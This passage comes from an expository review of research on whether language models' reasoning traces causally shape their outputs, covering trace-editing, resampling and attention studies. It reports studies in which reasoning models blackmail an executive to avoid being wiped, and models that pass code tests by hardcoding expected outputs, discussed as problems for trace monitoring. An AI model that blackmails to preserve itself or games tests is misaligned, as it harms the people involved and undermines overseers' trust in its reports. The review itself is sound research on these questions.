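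A growing tendency to go along with whatever is in the context could also produce this agreement. A model with this tendency would acknowledge hints and adopt altered conclusions more often, without evaluating either. This is only an inference, but it fits the finding that training data with instruction-following tasks produced the most consistent gains in monitorability. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, "rather than stronger causal reliance on reasoning traces".

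Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have one fixed effect on these scores. QwQ and OR1, which had low consistency, are finished models with 32 billion parameters. The 2026 study followed much smaller models for 800 training steps, and most of the gain in monitorability came in the first 300.

### RFEval and its two conditions

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) put a flawed argument at the start of the trace instead of the end. The model continues from that argument as if it had written it, then gives an explanation and an answer. Its original trace is no longer in the context, so it can't copy its original answer from there.

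The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven tasks: code generation, mathematics, logic, reading tables, understanding medical abstracts, legal decisions and judging whether a scientific paper is acceptable. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments. It also labelled the stance of each part of a response, meaning the answer that part supports, and its labels agreed with human ones about 95% of the time.

A response has to meet two conditions to count as faithful:

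- **Stance consistency:** each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies a flaw that justifies the change. This must hold for the model's normal response and for the one with the inserted argument.
- **Causal influence:** the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer differs from its stance in the normal response.

Han and colleagues counted only cases where the inserted argument supported a different answer than the model's normal reasoning did. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of these cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Average faithfulness was 70.2% for legal decisions, 28.1% for mathematics and 24.2% for code. In two model families, versions with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10 to 14 points lower than versions with supervised training alone.

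Part of the gap between tasks may come from differences in the quality of the inserted arguments, since a model that reasons well should not follow an argument that makes little sense. Human reviewers judged only 65% of the sampled arguments for code and 75% of those for mathematics suitable, compared with at least 95% for each of the other tasks, though there were only 20 judgments per task.

### Repeating the inserted conclusion

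Requiring both conditions does not exclude a model that merely repeats an inserted conclusion. Suppose a model normally supports option B in its reasoning and answer, and the experimenter inserts an argument for option C. The definitions give these results:

| What the model does next | Stance consistency | Causal influence | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats C without checking the argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
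| Checks the argument, accepts it and answers C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points out the flaw and returns to B | Yes | No | No |
| Returns to B without comment | No | No | No |

The copier passes because its reasoning and answer both support C, which differs from the model's normal answer. A model fails if it finds the flaw in the argument and explains it, because its reasoning and answer return to what they would have been otherwise. A case that fails only on causal influence must be an explained correction like this, since returning to B without explanation would also fail on consistency. Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures to missing causal influence, and many of these may be corrections that most readers would approve of.

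One example given of a faithful response looks very much like repetition. The question was how many kinds of abelian group, an algebraic structure, have 16 elements and meet a certain condition. The correct answer is three, but the inserted argument wrongly ruled one out and stopped just before the total. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model added one line, "So, the answer should be 2, which is option C," and ended its trace. Its explanation then repeated the list of groups and the error.

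Response lengths also suggest that models often just finish the argument they are given. On logic problems, Qwen3-32B normally wrote an average of 1,608 tokens, but only 47 after an inserted argument, and its faithfulness score was 88.6%. On code, it still wrote 7,453 tokens after the insertion and scored 24.7%. The higher score came from the task where the model wrote almost no further reasoning, although a short response doesn't prove copying, because a complete argument leaves little to add.

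### Bypass, self-correction and propagation

Scores for consistency and faithfulness combine reactions that mean different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates three reactions to an altered step. In a silent bypass, the model ignores the change and reaches its original answer. In self-correction, it points out the problem and recovers. In propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

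They took a model's correct multi-step answers, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The changes included wrong numbers, reversed conclusions, misleading analogies and confident claims that a wrong answer was right. The table shows what Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model, did in 21,238 continuations. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

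| Questions | Normal accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

For the same type of change, propagation was more common on questions that were harder for the model. Wrong numbers propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu conclude that a trace constrains the answer more as a model approaches the limit of its ability.

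This seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found that models followed altered conclusions more often on MMLU than on the harder GPQA. The difference may come from their choice of MMLU questions. All of them were from the global facts section, where Gemma had its highest propagation rate of any MMLU subject, 53.7%. These questions need little reasoning, but a model that is unsure of a fact has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models.

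The position of the altered step also mattered, but in the opposite direction from Garcia's experiments. Propagation fell from 33.5% when the change came a quarter of the way through the trace to 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. Garcia's models only had to read the solution, whereas Gemma had to write the rest itself. After a later change, there were fewer steps left for the error to affect, and more of the correct reasoning was already in place.

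When a change propagates to the answer, we still can't tell whether the model copied the changed text or reasoned from a false step. On BIG-Bench Hard, all five types of text change propagated in 32% to 44% of cases, including one that only asserted a wrong answer and one that reversed a step of the logic. An assertion in the middle of a trace therefore didn't affect the answer much more than other changes did, whereas the answer line at the end of Garcia's solutions had an unusually strong effect.

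Bypass and self-correction both end in the original answer, so only the text in between can distinguish them, and labels based on that text can be unreliable. When Jia and Mu had a model classify the 15,336 continuations without propagation, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed 97.4% of the time, but their consensus matched the study's original three-way labels in only 76.0% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the model had labelled the continuation a self-correction and the people had labelled it a bypass.

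Researchers should count all three reactions separately because each implies something different about how much the model relies on its reasoning. Self-correction shows that the model compared the altered step with other information, either in its context or learned in training. A bypass is no evidence that the step affected the decision. A researcher who counted only changed answers would not distinguish between the two.

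### From an option to an essay

In the high street example, an experimenter could leave the full draft arguing for closure in the trace and add, "On reflection, argue against closure." If the essay then opposed closure, the added sentence would have overridden the draft's thesis, so the model could not have delivered the draft unchanged. That would still be weak evidence that the model had weighed any reasons, because the added sentence might work as an instruction, much like the direct conclusions in the 2025 study.

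If the essay still favoured closure, its stance would show even less, because the model might have copied the draft word for word or gone back to the considerations and written a new essay with the same thesis. This difference can't arise with a multiple-choice answer, where the chosen option is the whole answer. In an essay, the thesis may take up one sentence, and the other 290 words may or may not come from the draft.

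The rates from multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to how likely a model is to reuse a draft, because reusing a finished essay saves nearly all the work of writing one, while repeating a letter saves almost none. Models that reject a wrong option might therefore still reuse a draft whose thesis is abandoned at the end of the trace, though none of these four studies tested that. Even if the final essay has a different thesis, the model may have copied most of the draft's wording.

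## Interventions on lists, images and translations

Images, translations and lists of great scientists have no single correct version, so they are more like essays than multiple-choice answers. Researchers have altered the text that models write before producing each of these kinds of output. Some of their controls help separate copying from reasoning, although that was not the researchers' aim.

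### Leaving Einstein off the list

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced Thought Injection in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", and for each one found an item that models nearly always included, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace saying that it should leave the item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

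Every inserted sentence also gave a reason. The "plausible" reason for Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The "extreme" reason, written partly in capitals, was that he was human and the model hated humans. Three open models answered each request 100 times with each version of the sentence and 100 times without an insertion, for a total of 45,000 responses. The table shows how many lists included the expected item.

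| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Inclusion fell from above 99% to between 7% and 44%. The average for Qwen3-8B with plausible reasons is doubtful, because the appendix gives a median fall of 58 percentage points, which is too low to be compatible with the average fall of 86 points in the table. Inclusion fell on all 46 requests in that analysis, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

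The trace did not yet contain a list when the sentence was inserted. The model kept reasoning and may have drafted a list without Einstein, then copied it. The experiment therefore resembles the comparison with a rewritten draft in the high street example. It shows that the inserted sentence changed a decision, but not whether it affected the final list directly or through a draft.

### A reason joined to an instruction

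A model that left Einstein out might have accepted the reason or just obeyed the instruction. No condition in the main experiment contained only one of the two, but the results suggest that the models were obeying the instruction. Hatred of humans is not a reason to leave out Einstein in particular, since it would rule out every other scientist too. Yet Qwen3-235B omitted the item about as often with this reason as with the plausible one, and DeepSeek-R1 omitted it more often. The extreme sentences also gave a stronger instruction, with "must" instead of "should" and the ban repeated at the end, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 followed them more.

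In a case study of one request, Hao and colleagues placed the same ban on including Abraham Lincoln in the user's prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the trace. DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out each time. It described the ban as the user's wish when it came from the user and as its own decision when it came from the trace. One request is little evidence, but the model evidently could follow the ban without treating it as its own reasoning.

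When the researchers asked why the expected item was missing, the models acknowledged extreme inserted reasons in 1% to 18% of cases and plausible ones in 14% to 71%.

### Replacing the text before an image

Some image generators write a passage of text, called a think block, before they draw. Developers usually judge its value by comparing the images with and without it. Deleting the passage removes its length, the name of the object, the description and the reasoning together, so a lower score doesn't show which of them mattered. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) instead replaced the passage with texts that kept some of these features and dropped others, while keeping the user's prompt, the generator and the random seeds the same.

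The main image generator was BAGEL-7B-MoT, and the 215 prompts came from WISE, a benchmark that describes things without naming them. One prompt called for a bird embodying French heritage, but BAGEL's reasoning concluded that the image should show a spaniel in a palace. A vision model scored how well each image matched the benchmark's explanation, from 0 to 2. Images generated without a think block averaged 0.87.

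| Text in the think block | Average words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| General photographic advice | 139 | −0.05 |
| BAGEL's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| BAGEL's own name for the object | 8 | +0.20 |
| One sentence from an unrelated model | 30 | +0.34 |
| The benchmark's explanation | 37 | +0.64 |

The photographic advice matched the length of BAGEL's reasoning but didn't mention the object. It didn't help, so length alone can't explain the gain from reasoning. The unrelated model was Qwen3-8B, a language model with no prior exposure to the generator. On the prompts that both covered, its sentence scored only 0.04 below BAGEL's own reasoning, with a standard error of 0.04. In two other systems, Qwen3-8B's sentence did at least as well as the generator's own plan, and the photographic advice again lowered the score slightly. The benchmark's explanation scored higher than BAGEL's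 reasoning, but this lead is less certain because human annotators found almost no difference between the two.

Names helped mainly when they were correct. Before the main test, the researchers had BAGEL name what each prompt described, and it was right for 53% of the 175 prompts they checked. Writing that name in the think block raised the score by 0.33 when the name was right and by 0.05 when it was wrong. For the prompts BAGEL had misnamed, the benchmark's explanation added 0.56 and BAGEL's own reasoning added 0.21. The gain seems to come mostly from identifying what to draw.

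Unlike an essay, an image can't copy wording except as lettering in the picture, so a sentence about a raccoon can affect the image only through what it describes. These experiments therefore rule out the simplest form of content copying, but not the use of a ready-made description. BAGEL's image improved about as much after a sentence written by Qwen3-8B as after BAGEL's own reasoning. An output can therefore depend on the text before it regardless of how that text was produced, just as an essay can depend on a draft that ignored the listed reasons.

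Xu and colleagues say their tests don't show whether a model has to reason to produce a good description. In one check, Qwen3-8B identified the object in 49.3% of prompts when it answered directly and 53.5% when it reasoned first. The difference of 4.2 percentage points has a standard error of 3.3, so it could be due to chance.

### Changing one detail of the plan

The same team also edited single details. They wrote 20 plans for scenes such as a tidy kitchen counter, each specifying a colour, a number of objects, a left-right arrangement and an object to leave out. The user's prompt specified none of these. After changing one detail, they measured how much more often the image showed the new version than under the original plan. The table gives the increase in percentage points. T2I-R1 is a generator whose developers trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning, and SDXL is an older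 one that receives the plan as part of its prompt.

| Edited detail | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 67 | 75 | 53 |
| Number | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Left-right arrangement | 20 | 43 | −2 |
| Absent object made present | 37 | 57 | 27 |

Much of the generators' weak response to edited numbers comes from their inability to count, not from ignoring the think block. Moving the details to the user's prompt helped only a little. When the prompt asked for exactly two objects, BAGEL complied 43% of the time, compared with 18% when no text mentioned a number. An experimenter who edited only the numbers might therefore wrongly conclude that the generators ignored their plans.

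A test can also misleadingly show zero effect when the generator never receives the deleted text, as happened with SDXL. Its text encoder reads only 77 tokens, and most of the plans that Qwen3-8B wrote for it were longer. Cutting the plans to fit left 272 of 286 images byte-identical. A language model writing an essay normally has the whole trace in its context, so zero effect there would need a different explanation.

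Xu and colleagues say that an AI assistant wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under their direction, and that they checked every number against the released results. Their main comparisons also held up with a second judge model and on a small set of images that people scored, but the editing experiment covered only 20 scenes and four kinds of detail.

### Supplying better drafts to a translator

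In translation, a model can again copy words, and researchers can score the draft as well as the final text. Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to write different traces before translating a sentence. One version wrote fragments (short phrases paired with their translations), another wrote a full draft, and a third wrote fragments followed by a draft. The prompt included up to three similar sentences with their translations. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written the training traces without seeing the correct translations.

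The researchers tested the models on 16,000 sentences from 16 combinations of language and subject. Their main score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. Fragments raised the score by up to 0.4 points, but drafts did not help. With no similar sentences in the prompt, the draft version scored 36.8, while a model trained to translate directly scored 38.3.

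The team then replaced the draft version's drafts with ones written by the larger model. The final translations improved by 2.2 BLEU points when the prompt contained no similar sentences, by 1.2 with one, by 0.7 with two and not at all with three. So the final translation depended on the draft, but less so when the prompt contained more similar sentences. For the version that also wrote fragments, supplying both fragments and drafts from the larger model added 1.3 points with no similar sentences and almost nothing otherwise.

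Bouthors and colleagues report an "extraction rate" for the fragments, but it compares them with the example translations, so it doesn't show how much of a draft reached the final text. The BLEU scores give some indication. In the version with fragments and drafts, the model's drafts scored about 30, while its final translations averaged between 38.2 and 46.6, depending on the number of similar sentences. If the model had copied its drafts unchanged, the final translations would also have scored about 30, so it must often have revised the draft or translated the sentence afresh. A model can therefore write a complete draft and still depart from it, at least when the draft is poor.

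### How a draft came about and how good it is

Bouthors and colleagues also found that the fragments preceding the drafts covered 81% of the words in the larger model's drafts and 98% of those in the smaller model's own. The smaller model mostly joined its fragments, while the larger one rephrased them more freely. The larger model's drafts were still better by about 8 BLEU points, so a draft that follows the earlier part of its trace very closely can be worse than one that follows it loosely.

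Supplying a better draft tests only whether the final translation responds to the draft. It can't show how the model produced its own draft, because a language model given the same words in the same context will respond in the same way whoever wrote them. To learn that, the researchers had to compare the draft with what came before it. Word coverage only partly answers the question, because the fragments are small pieces of translation, not reasons for it. The 98% may only mean that the model copied text from one part of its trace to another.

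Another translation study suggests that the draft text may be the most useful part of a trace. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters translated about equally well with and without a trace. They also trained a smaller model on several kinds of trace written by a stronger model. Training on step-by-step explanations of how to translate the sentence was no better than training without traces, but training on traces built from a series of tasks, such as analysing the sentence, translating it and revising the result, raised the score by up to 3.5 BLEU points.

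Zebaze and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to the translation attempts within the traces. Drafts did not help in the other study, but the two findings are compatible if a draft has to be good to be useful. Reasons may also matter less for a translation than for an essay, because the source sentence already fixes what the translation must say, whereas someone writing about the high street has to choose a side.

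### Letting the model rewrite the rest of its trace

Handwritten insertions and borrowed drafts can contain text that the model would never have written itself. Researchers can avoid this with on-policy resampling. They cut the trace at some sentence and have the model write the rest again many times, so all the new text comes from the model's own distribution. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to extend *Thought Anchors*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers.

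One of their scenarios concerned an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the team collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled the rest of the trace 100 times from each sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. This is a decision-level measure. With *S*ᵢ for a sentence in the trace and *A* for the category of the response, the sentence's importance is:

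$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid S_i \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*ₖₗ, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The replacement sentence must differ in meaning from the original. Since a model often returns to an idea a few sentences later, the researchers also resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace.

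Sentences in which the model put its own survival first were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), so this stated motive had little influence on the decision in this scenario. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, had a larger effect. That effect is harder to interpret, because a plan could guide further reasoning or just record a decision that the model then carries out.

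### Why a stated answer can score close to zero

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had very little causal effect. Given the earlier reasoning, the model would almost always have rejected the applicant without it.

Garcia found a large effect when he changed the answer line in arithmetic solutions, but the two results don't conflict. He tested what a model does when the stated answer is wrong, while resampling tests what the model would have written instead. Suppose an experimenter deleted the draft of the high street essay and let the model continue. If the reasons had already settled the thesis, the model would probably write another draft in favour of closure, and the original draft would have little measured effect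 on the thesis. Resampling with a decision-level measure should therefore avoid the high scores that come from losing a draft's wording, though it wouldn't show how much of a draft the essay copied.

The team also used resampling to trace how a misleading hint influenced a model's answers. They took traces that a distilled model had written after seeing a professor's supposed opinion, moved increasingly long opening portions to a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. Across 40 questions, the share of completions giving the suggested answer usually rose gradually as the portion grew. If the influence came only from a stated answer, that share should have jumped where the answer appeared. At least part of the hint's influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning steps.

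Most steps may matter little once a model has reached a decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar test of whether models refuse or comply with a request. The researchers sampled eight final responses from successive points in the traces of four models and labelled each by its decision. They classed the large majority of trace segments as "performative".

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

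Macar and colleagues inserted doubts, ethical considerations and similar thoughts into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. They compared handwritten sentences with their own method, which takes sentences with the same kind of meaning from the model's resampled text. The handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome. The resampled ones had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences left the text just after them unaffected in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones.

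Thought Injection also used handwritten sentences, but they had very large effects. This is probably because they told the model what to leave out, whereas a doubt leaves the model to work out how to respond. That is only an inference, since the tasks and the positions of the insertions also differed. Still, it suggests that an experimenter working with essays who inserts a handwritten consideration and sees no change should be slow to conclude that the model ignores its reasons. The model may have rejected the sentence because it didn't fit its surroundings.

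### The gap for essays, stories and plans

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes the reasons in a model's trace for an essay, story or written plan and measures the effect on the finished text. The blackmail study comes closest, since its responses can include whole emails, but it scored only the assistant's actions.

The closest experiment on plans concerns software agents that move files. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes pairs of task histories that differ in whether a particular file is locked. When the reasoning matched the history, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs if it was unlocked, and never if it was locked. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, the model moved it in 43 pairs. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 41 of 104.

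The agents therefore often followed the supplied reasoning even when it contradicted the history in their context. But the researchers swapped the whole trace, as in the mediation studies, so an agent could have repeated the choice of file stated in it without using the reasons for that choice.

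## Evidence from attention and activations

Altering a trace shows whether the output changes, but not which words of the trace the model used to write a particular word of the output. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation between the trace and the output.

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. As the model computes the next token, each head assigns a weight to every token so far and passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to 1. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token in each layer.

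### How a model copies a phrase

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of attention head that continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A has just occurred again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

The high street draft opens with "Our high street is older than the car". Suppose the model is writing the final essay and has reached "Our high street is older than the". Treating each word as one token, copying the next word takes two heads in different layers:

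1. In an earlier layer, one head adds information to each token about the token before it. The draft's "car" therefore carries a record that it came after "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the essay's latest word, "the", with these records. It gives a high weight to the draft's "car" and raises that word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Once the model has written "car", the same process produces the comma, then "and". Attention moves one word forward in the draft for each new word of the essay. The word "the" also appears in the reasons, as in "the bypass", but an induction head can match several recent tokens, and only the draft contains "older than the".

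Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English is no help. They studied 34 models. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the models' use of earlier context, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a "copy head" in Qwen3-8B whose attention forms a diagonal line when the model copies a span of text forward.

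### Copying words and copying meaning

Overlap measures miss copying when the model paraphrases its draft, and a search for ordinary induction heads could miss it too. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. They call these concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads. For example, "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Some heads raised the probability of "ax" before the model had written "w", so they must have carried information about more than the next token.

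Researchers separately disabled the top token heads and the top concept heads in Llama-2-7b by replacing their activations with averages. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy lists of English words with either set disabled, so each set can substitute for the other on that task.

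With the top 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it was prompted to copy. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from a literary sentence and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line equivalent.

A model could therefore reuse a draft's content through the concept heads while repeating few of its exact words. If an experimenter disabled only the token heads and the essay made the same points in new wording, the model could still have copied the draft. But activity in the concept heads wouldn't prove that it had, because the same heads might carry "disabled visitors" from the considerations into the essay. The study also used models without reasoning traces and concepts of at most a few tokens, so it is unclear whether these heads could carry the point of a whole sentence.

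### Heads that follow the trace

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined three distilled DeepSeek R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning traces raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.5% to 94.1% for the largest model and by 9 to 11 percentage points for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues then measured attention in 100 responses per model from MATH-500 and another 100 from WildBench, a set of real user requests that includes creative writing. Averaged over all heads, the answer's tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than to earlier parts of the answer and more than to the question. They plot these shares without stating percentages. The averages are hard to interpret because some heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly, so a long trace receives a large share just because it is long.

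In each model, the ten heads that attended most to the trace were mainly in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. In the paper's mathematics examples, these heads usually attended to the start of the trace when the answer began and moved forward through the trace as the answer progressed. This path of attention often ended near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had started to check its solution. Sometimes several paths ran in parallel, perhaps because the trace contained more than one solution.

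Zhang and colleagues conclude that these heads closely track the reasoning, but copying would also produce a diagonal path. A mathematics trace normally works through the solution in order, and the answer then presents it in the same order. The heads would therefore move through the trace in order whether the model was checking each step or just rewriting it.

The reasoning-focus heads overlapped very little with the ten strongest induction heads, which is some evidence against word-for-word copying. However, the team found induction heads using simple repeated sequences, such as "one two three one two three", and did not look for concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues found those mostly in early to middle layers, so some reasoning-focus heads might be copying meaning, but nobody seems to have checked. Eight of the ten reasoning-focus heads were the same on WildBench as on MATH-500,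 but the published examples of diagonal paths are all from mathematics.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found the same forward movement on arithmetic problems, along with repeated returns to the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. Three annotators agreed that this pattern was present in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones, all from one model. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign of internal certainty. It could also mean that the trace contained a clear solution to restate, since a muddled trace has no orderly text to follow. The returns to the plan are more interesting, because copying the solution in order would not require them.

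### What activation patching changed

High attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage affected the answer, so Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching, which runs a model on two similar inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. They paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model wrote a trace and an answer for each. The researchers then gave both traces the same closing phrase, except for the stated answer, and padded the texts to equal length.

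They copied activations from the first run into the second, one token and one layer at a time, and measured the effect as

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{second}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{first}} - \text{LD}_{\text{second}}}$$

Here LD is the logit of the first question's answer minus the logit of the second's. LD without a subscript is the value after patching, and the values with subscripts come from the two unpatched runs. A score of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first run's preference.

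In the example Zhang and colleagues present, patching the token that stated the answer in the trace raised the score to about 0.5 at most. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but if the two original runs were equally confident, a score of 0.5 would leave the model undecided between 5 and 6. Patching this token had the strongest effect in early and middle layers. In later layers the effect faded, and patching the last tokens before the answer began to matter instead. The middle layers therefore seem to move the stated answer from the trace to those last tokens. The same pattern appeared across the other test cases, of which there were 22 to 67 per model.

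Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer functionally depends on the reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Within the trace, they patched only the closing phrase, and the influential token was the stated answer. The experiment is similar to Garcia's answer-line experiment, but on activations instead of text. The effect was also stronger when the trace and the answer both put the result in a "boxed" tag. The researchers suggest that the repeated tag activated induction heads, which are a copying mechanism.

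To show that the answer depended on the reasons, the experiment would have needed to patch an earlier step, such as a count of the sides, and keep the effect from passing through the stated answer. In an essay, patching the draft could change the thesis even if the model had never used its list of considerations.

### Measuring the direct effect of the prompt

Jia and colleagues start from the opposite end and measure how much the prompt influences the answer without going through the trace. One of their measures compares the answer's probabilities with and without access to the prompt:

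$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid P,C)\;\|\;p(A \mid C)\,\big]$$

*P* is the prompt, *C* is the trace and *A* is the answer. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt gives the second distribution. A score near zero means the trace already supplies whatever the answer needs from the prompt.

The other measure uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to a tiny change in each token. Let *G*(*P*) be the sum of the gradients' sizes over the prompt's tokens, and let *G*(*C*) and *G*(*A*) be the same sums for the trace and the answer. Then

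$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G(P)}{G(P) + G(C) + G(A)}$$

This is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity. Grad-Nec is the same fraction with *G*(*C*) in the numerator. Removing the trace had ranked Qwen3-8B and a distilled model in the wrong order, but both gradient measures ranked them in the expected order.

The KL measure became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair code, the KL score rose and fell with the answer's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, while the gradient score varied more smoothly. Jia and colleagues suggest that a large KL value can partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

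A few confident words that the masking disrupts could dominate the score for a whole essay. Suppose the model gives the essay's next word, "car", a probability of 0.999. If masking the prompt lowers that to 0.99, the KL divergence is 0.007 nats. If the unusual masking happens to make the model prefer a synonym and "car" falls to 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 nats. For a word that started at 0.5, the same fall to 0.01 would give only 1.6 nats.

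Copied text is likely to create this condition, because once the model has begun to repeat a sentence from its draft, the next word is usually predictable. In the invented figures for the high street essay, the draft raised the typical probability of a word from 0.14 to 0.80, and the probability would be even higher for words in the middle of an unchanged sentence.

Gradients reduce the problem but don't remove it. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, so a word with probability 0.999 has a gradient about 500 times smaller than a word with probability 0.5, other things being equal. Converting gradients to shares cancels this factor for a single word. Over a whole essay, however, the score would mostly reflect the less certain words, and the copied words would hardly count. That might be useful for studying decisions, but it would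 understate how much of the wording came from the draft. Jia and colleagues describe the gradient scores as local estimates, not definitive causal tests.

Like the mediation studies, both measures treat the trace as a single unit, so the direct effect would still be low if the model copied a draft that ignored the listed reasons.

Something like this may have happened in the code experiments, where models learned to pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs in a lookup table. Jia and colleagues counted the trick as disclosed if the trace contained lookup code, and the training methods that produced more disclosure generally had higher Grad-Nec. In their published example, three of the four traces begin with ordinary-sounding remarks about bugs and then introduce, as a corrected version, the lookup table that reappears in the answer. Someone monitoring the model could spot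 the trick from the draft code but not from the stated reasons. Part of the higher Grad-Nec may just reflect copying from the draft. Summing the gradients for the reasons and the draft text separately would be a simple way to check.

### Attention at the points of choice

The studies of R1 models don't separate attention to a draft from attention to reasons, and nobody seems to have done so for essays. A test could compare the model's attention when it copies with its attention when it decides. While copying, the model should attend to each part of the draft as it writes the matching part of the essay. When it makes a choice that the draft didn't settle, such as adding an exemption for disabled visitors, it should attend to the relevant reasons.

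For the first pattern, an experimenter could adapt the centroid that Chen and colleagues used, which is the average position of an answer token's attention in the trace:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j \tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here *t*ⱼ is the position of trace token *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *P̃*ᵢⱼ is the share of output token *i*'s attention to the trace that goes to token *j*. The centroid calculation should cover only the draft. Otherwise, an output token that split its attention equally between reasons at 0.1 and a draft sentence at 0.9 would have a centroid of 0.5, a position it might not have attended to at all.

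The experimenter would then block attention to each passage and see what changes. The table gives the expected results.

| How the model wrote the essay | Attention for most words | Attention at a choice | Effect of blocking the draft | Effect of blocking the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the draft unchanged | Moves through the draft | Stays on the draft | Wording changes | Little change |
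| Copied the draft but added the exemption | Moves through the draft | Goes to the note on disabled visitors | Wording changes | Exemption disappears |
| Wrote from the reasons without using the draft | No steady path through the draft | Goes to the relevant reasons | Little change | Decisions change |

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), a study of medical coding, is the closest precedent. Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It wrote each code one character at a time, so it made each choice at a single token. Disabling eight of the model's 1,600 attention heads removed 62% of its preference for a code's first letter. Copying those heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of that preference.

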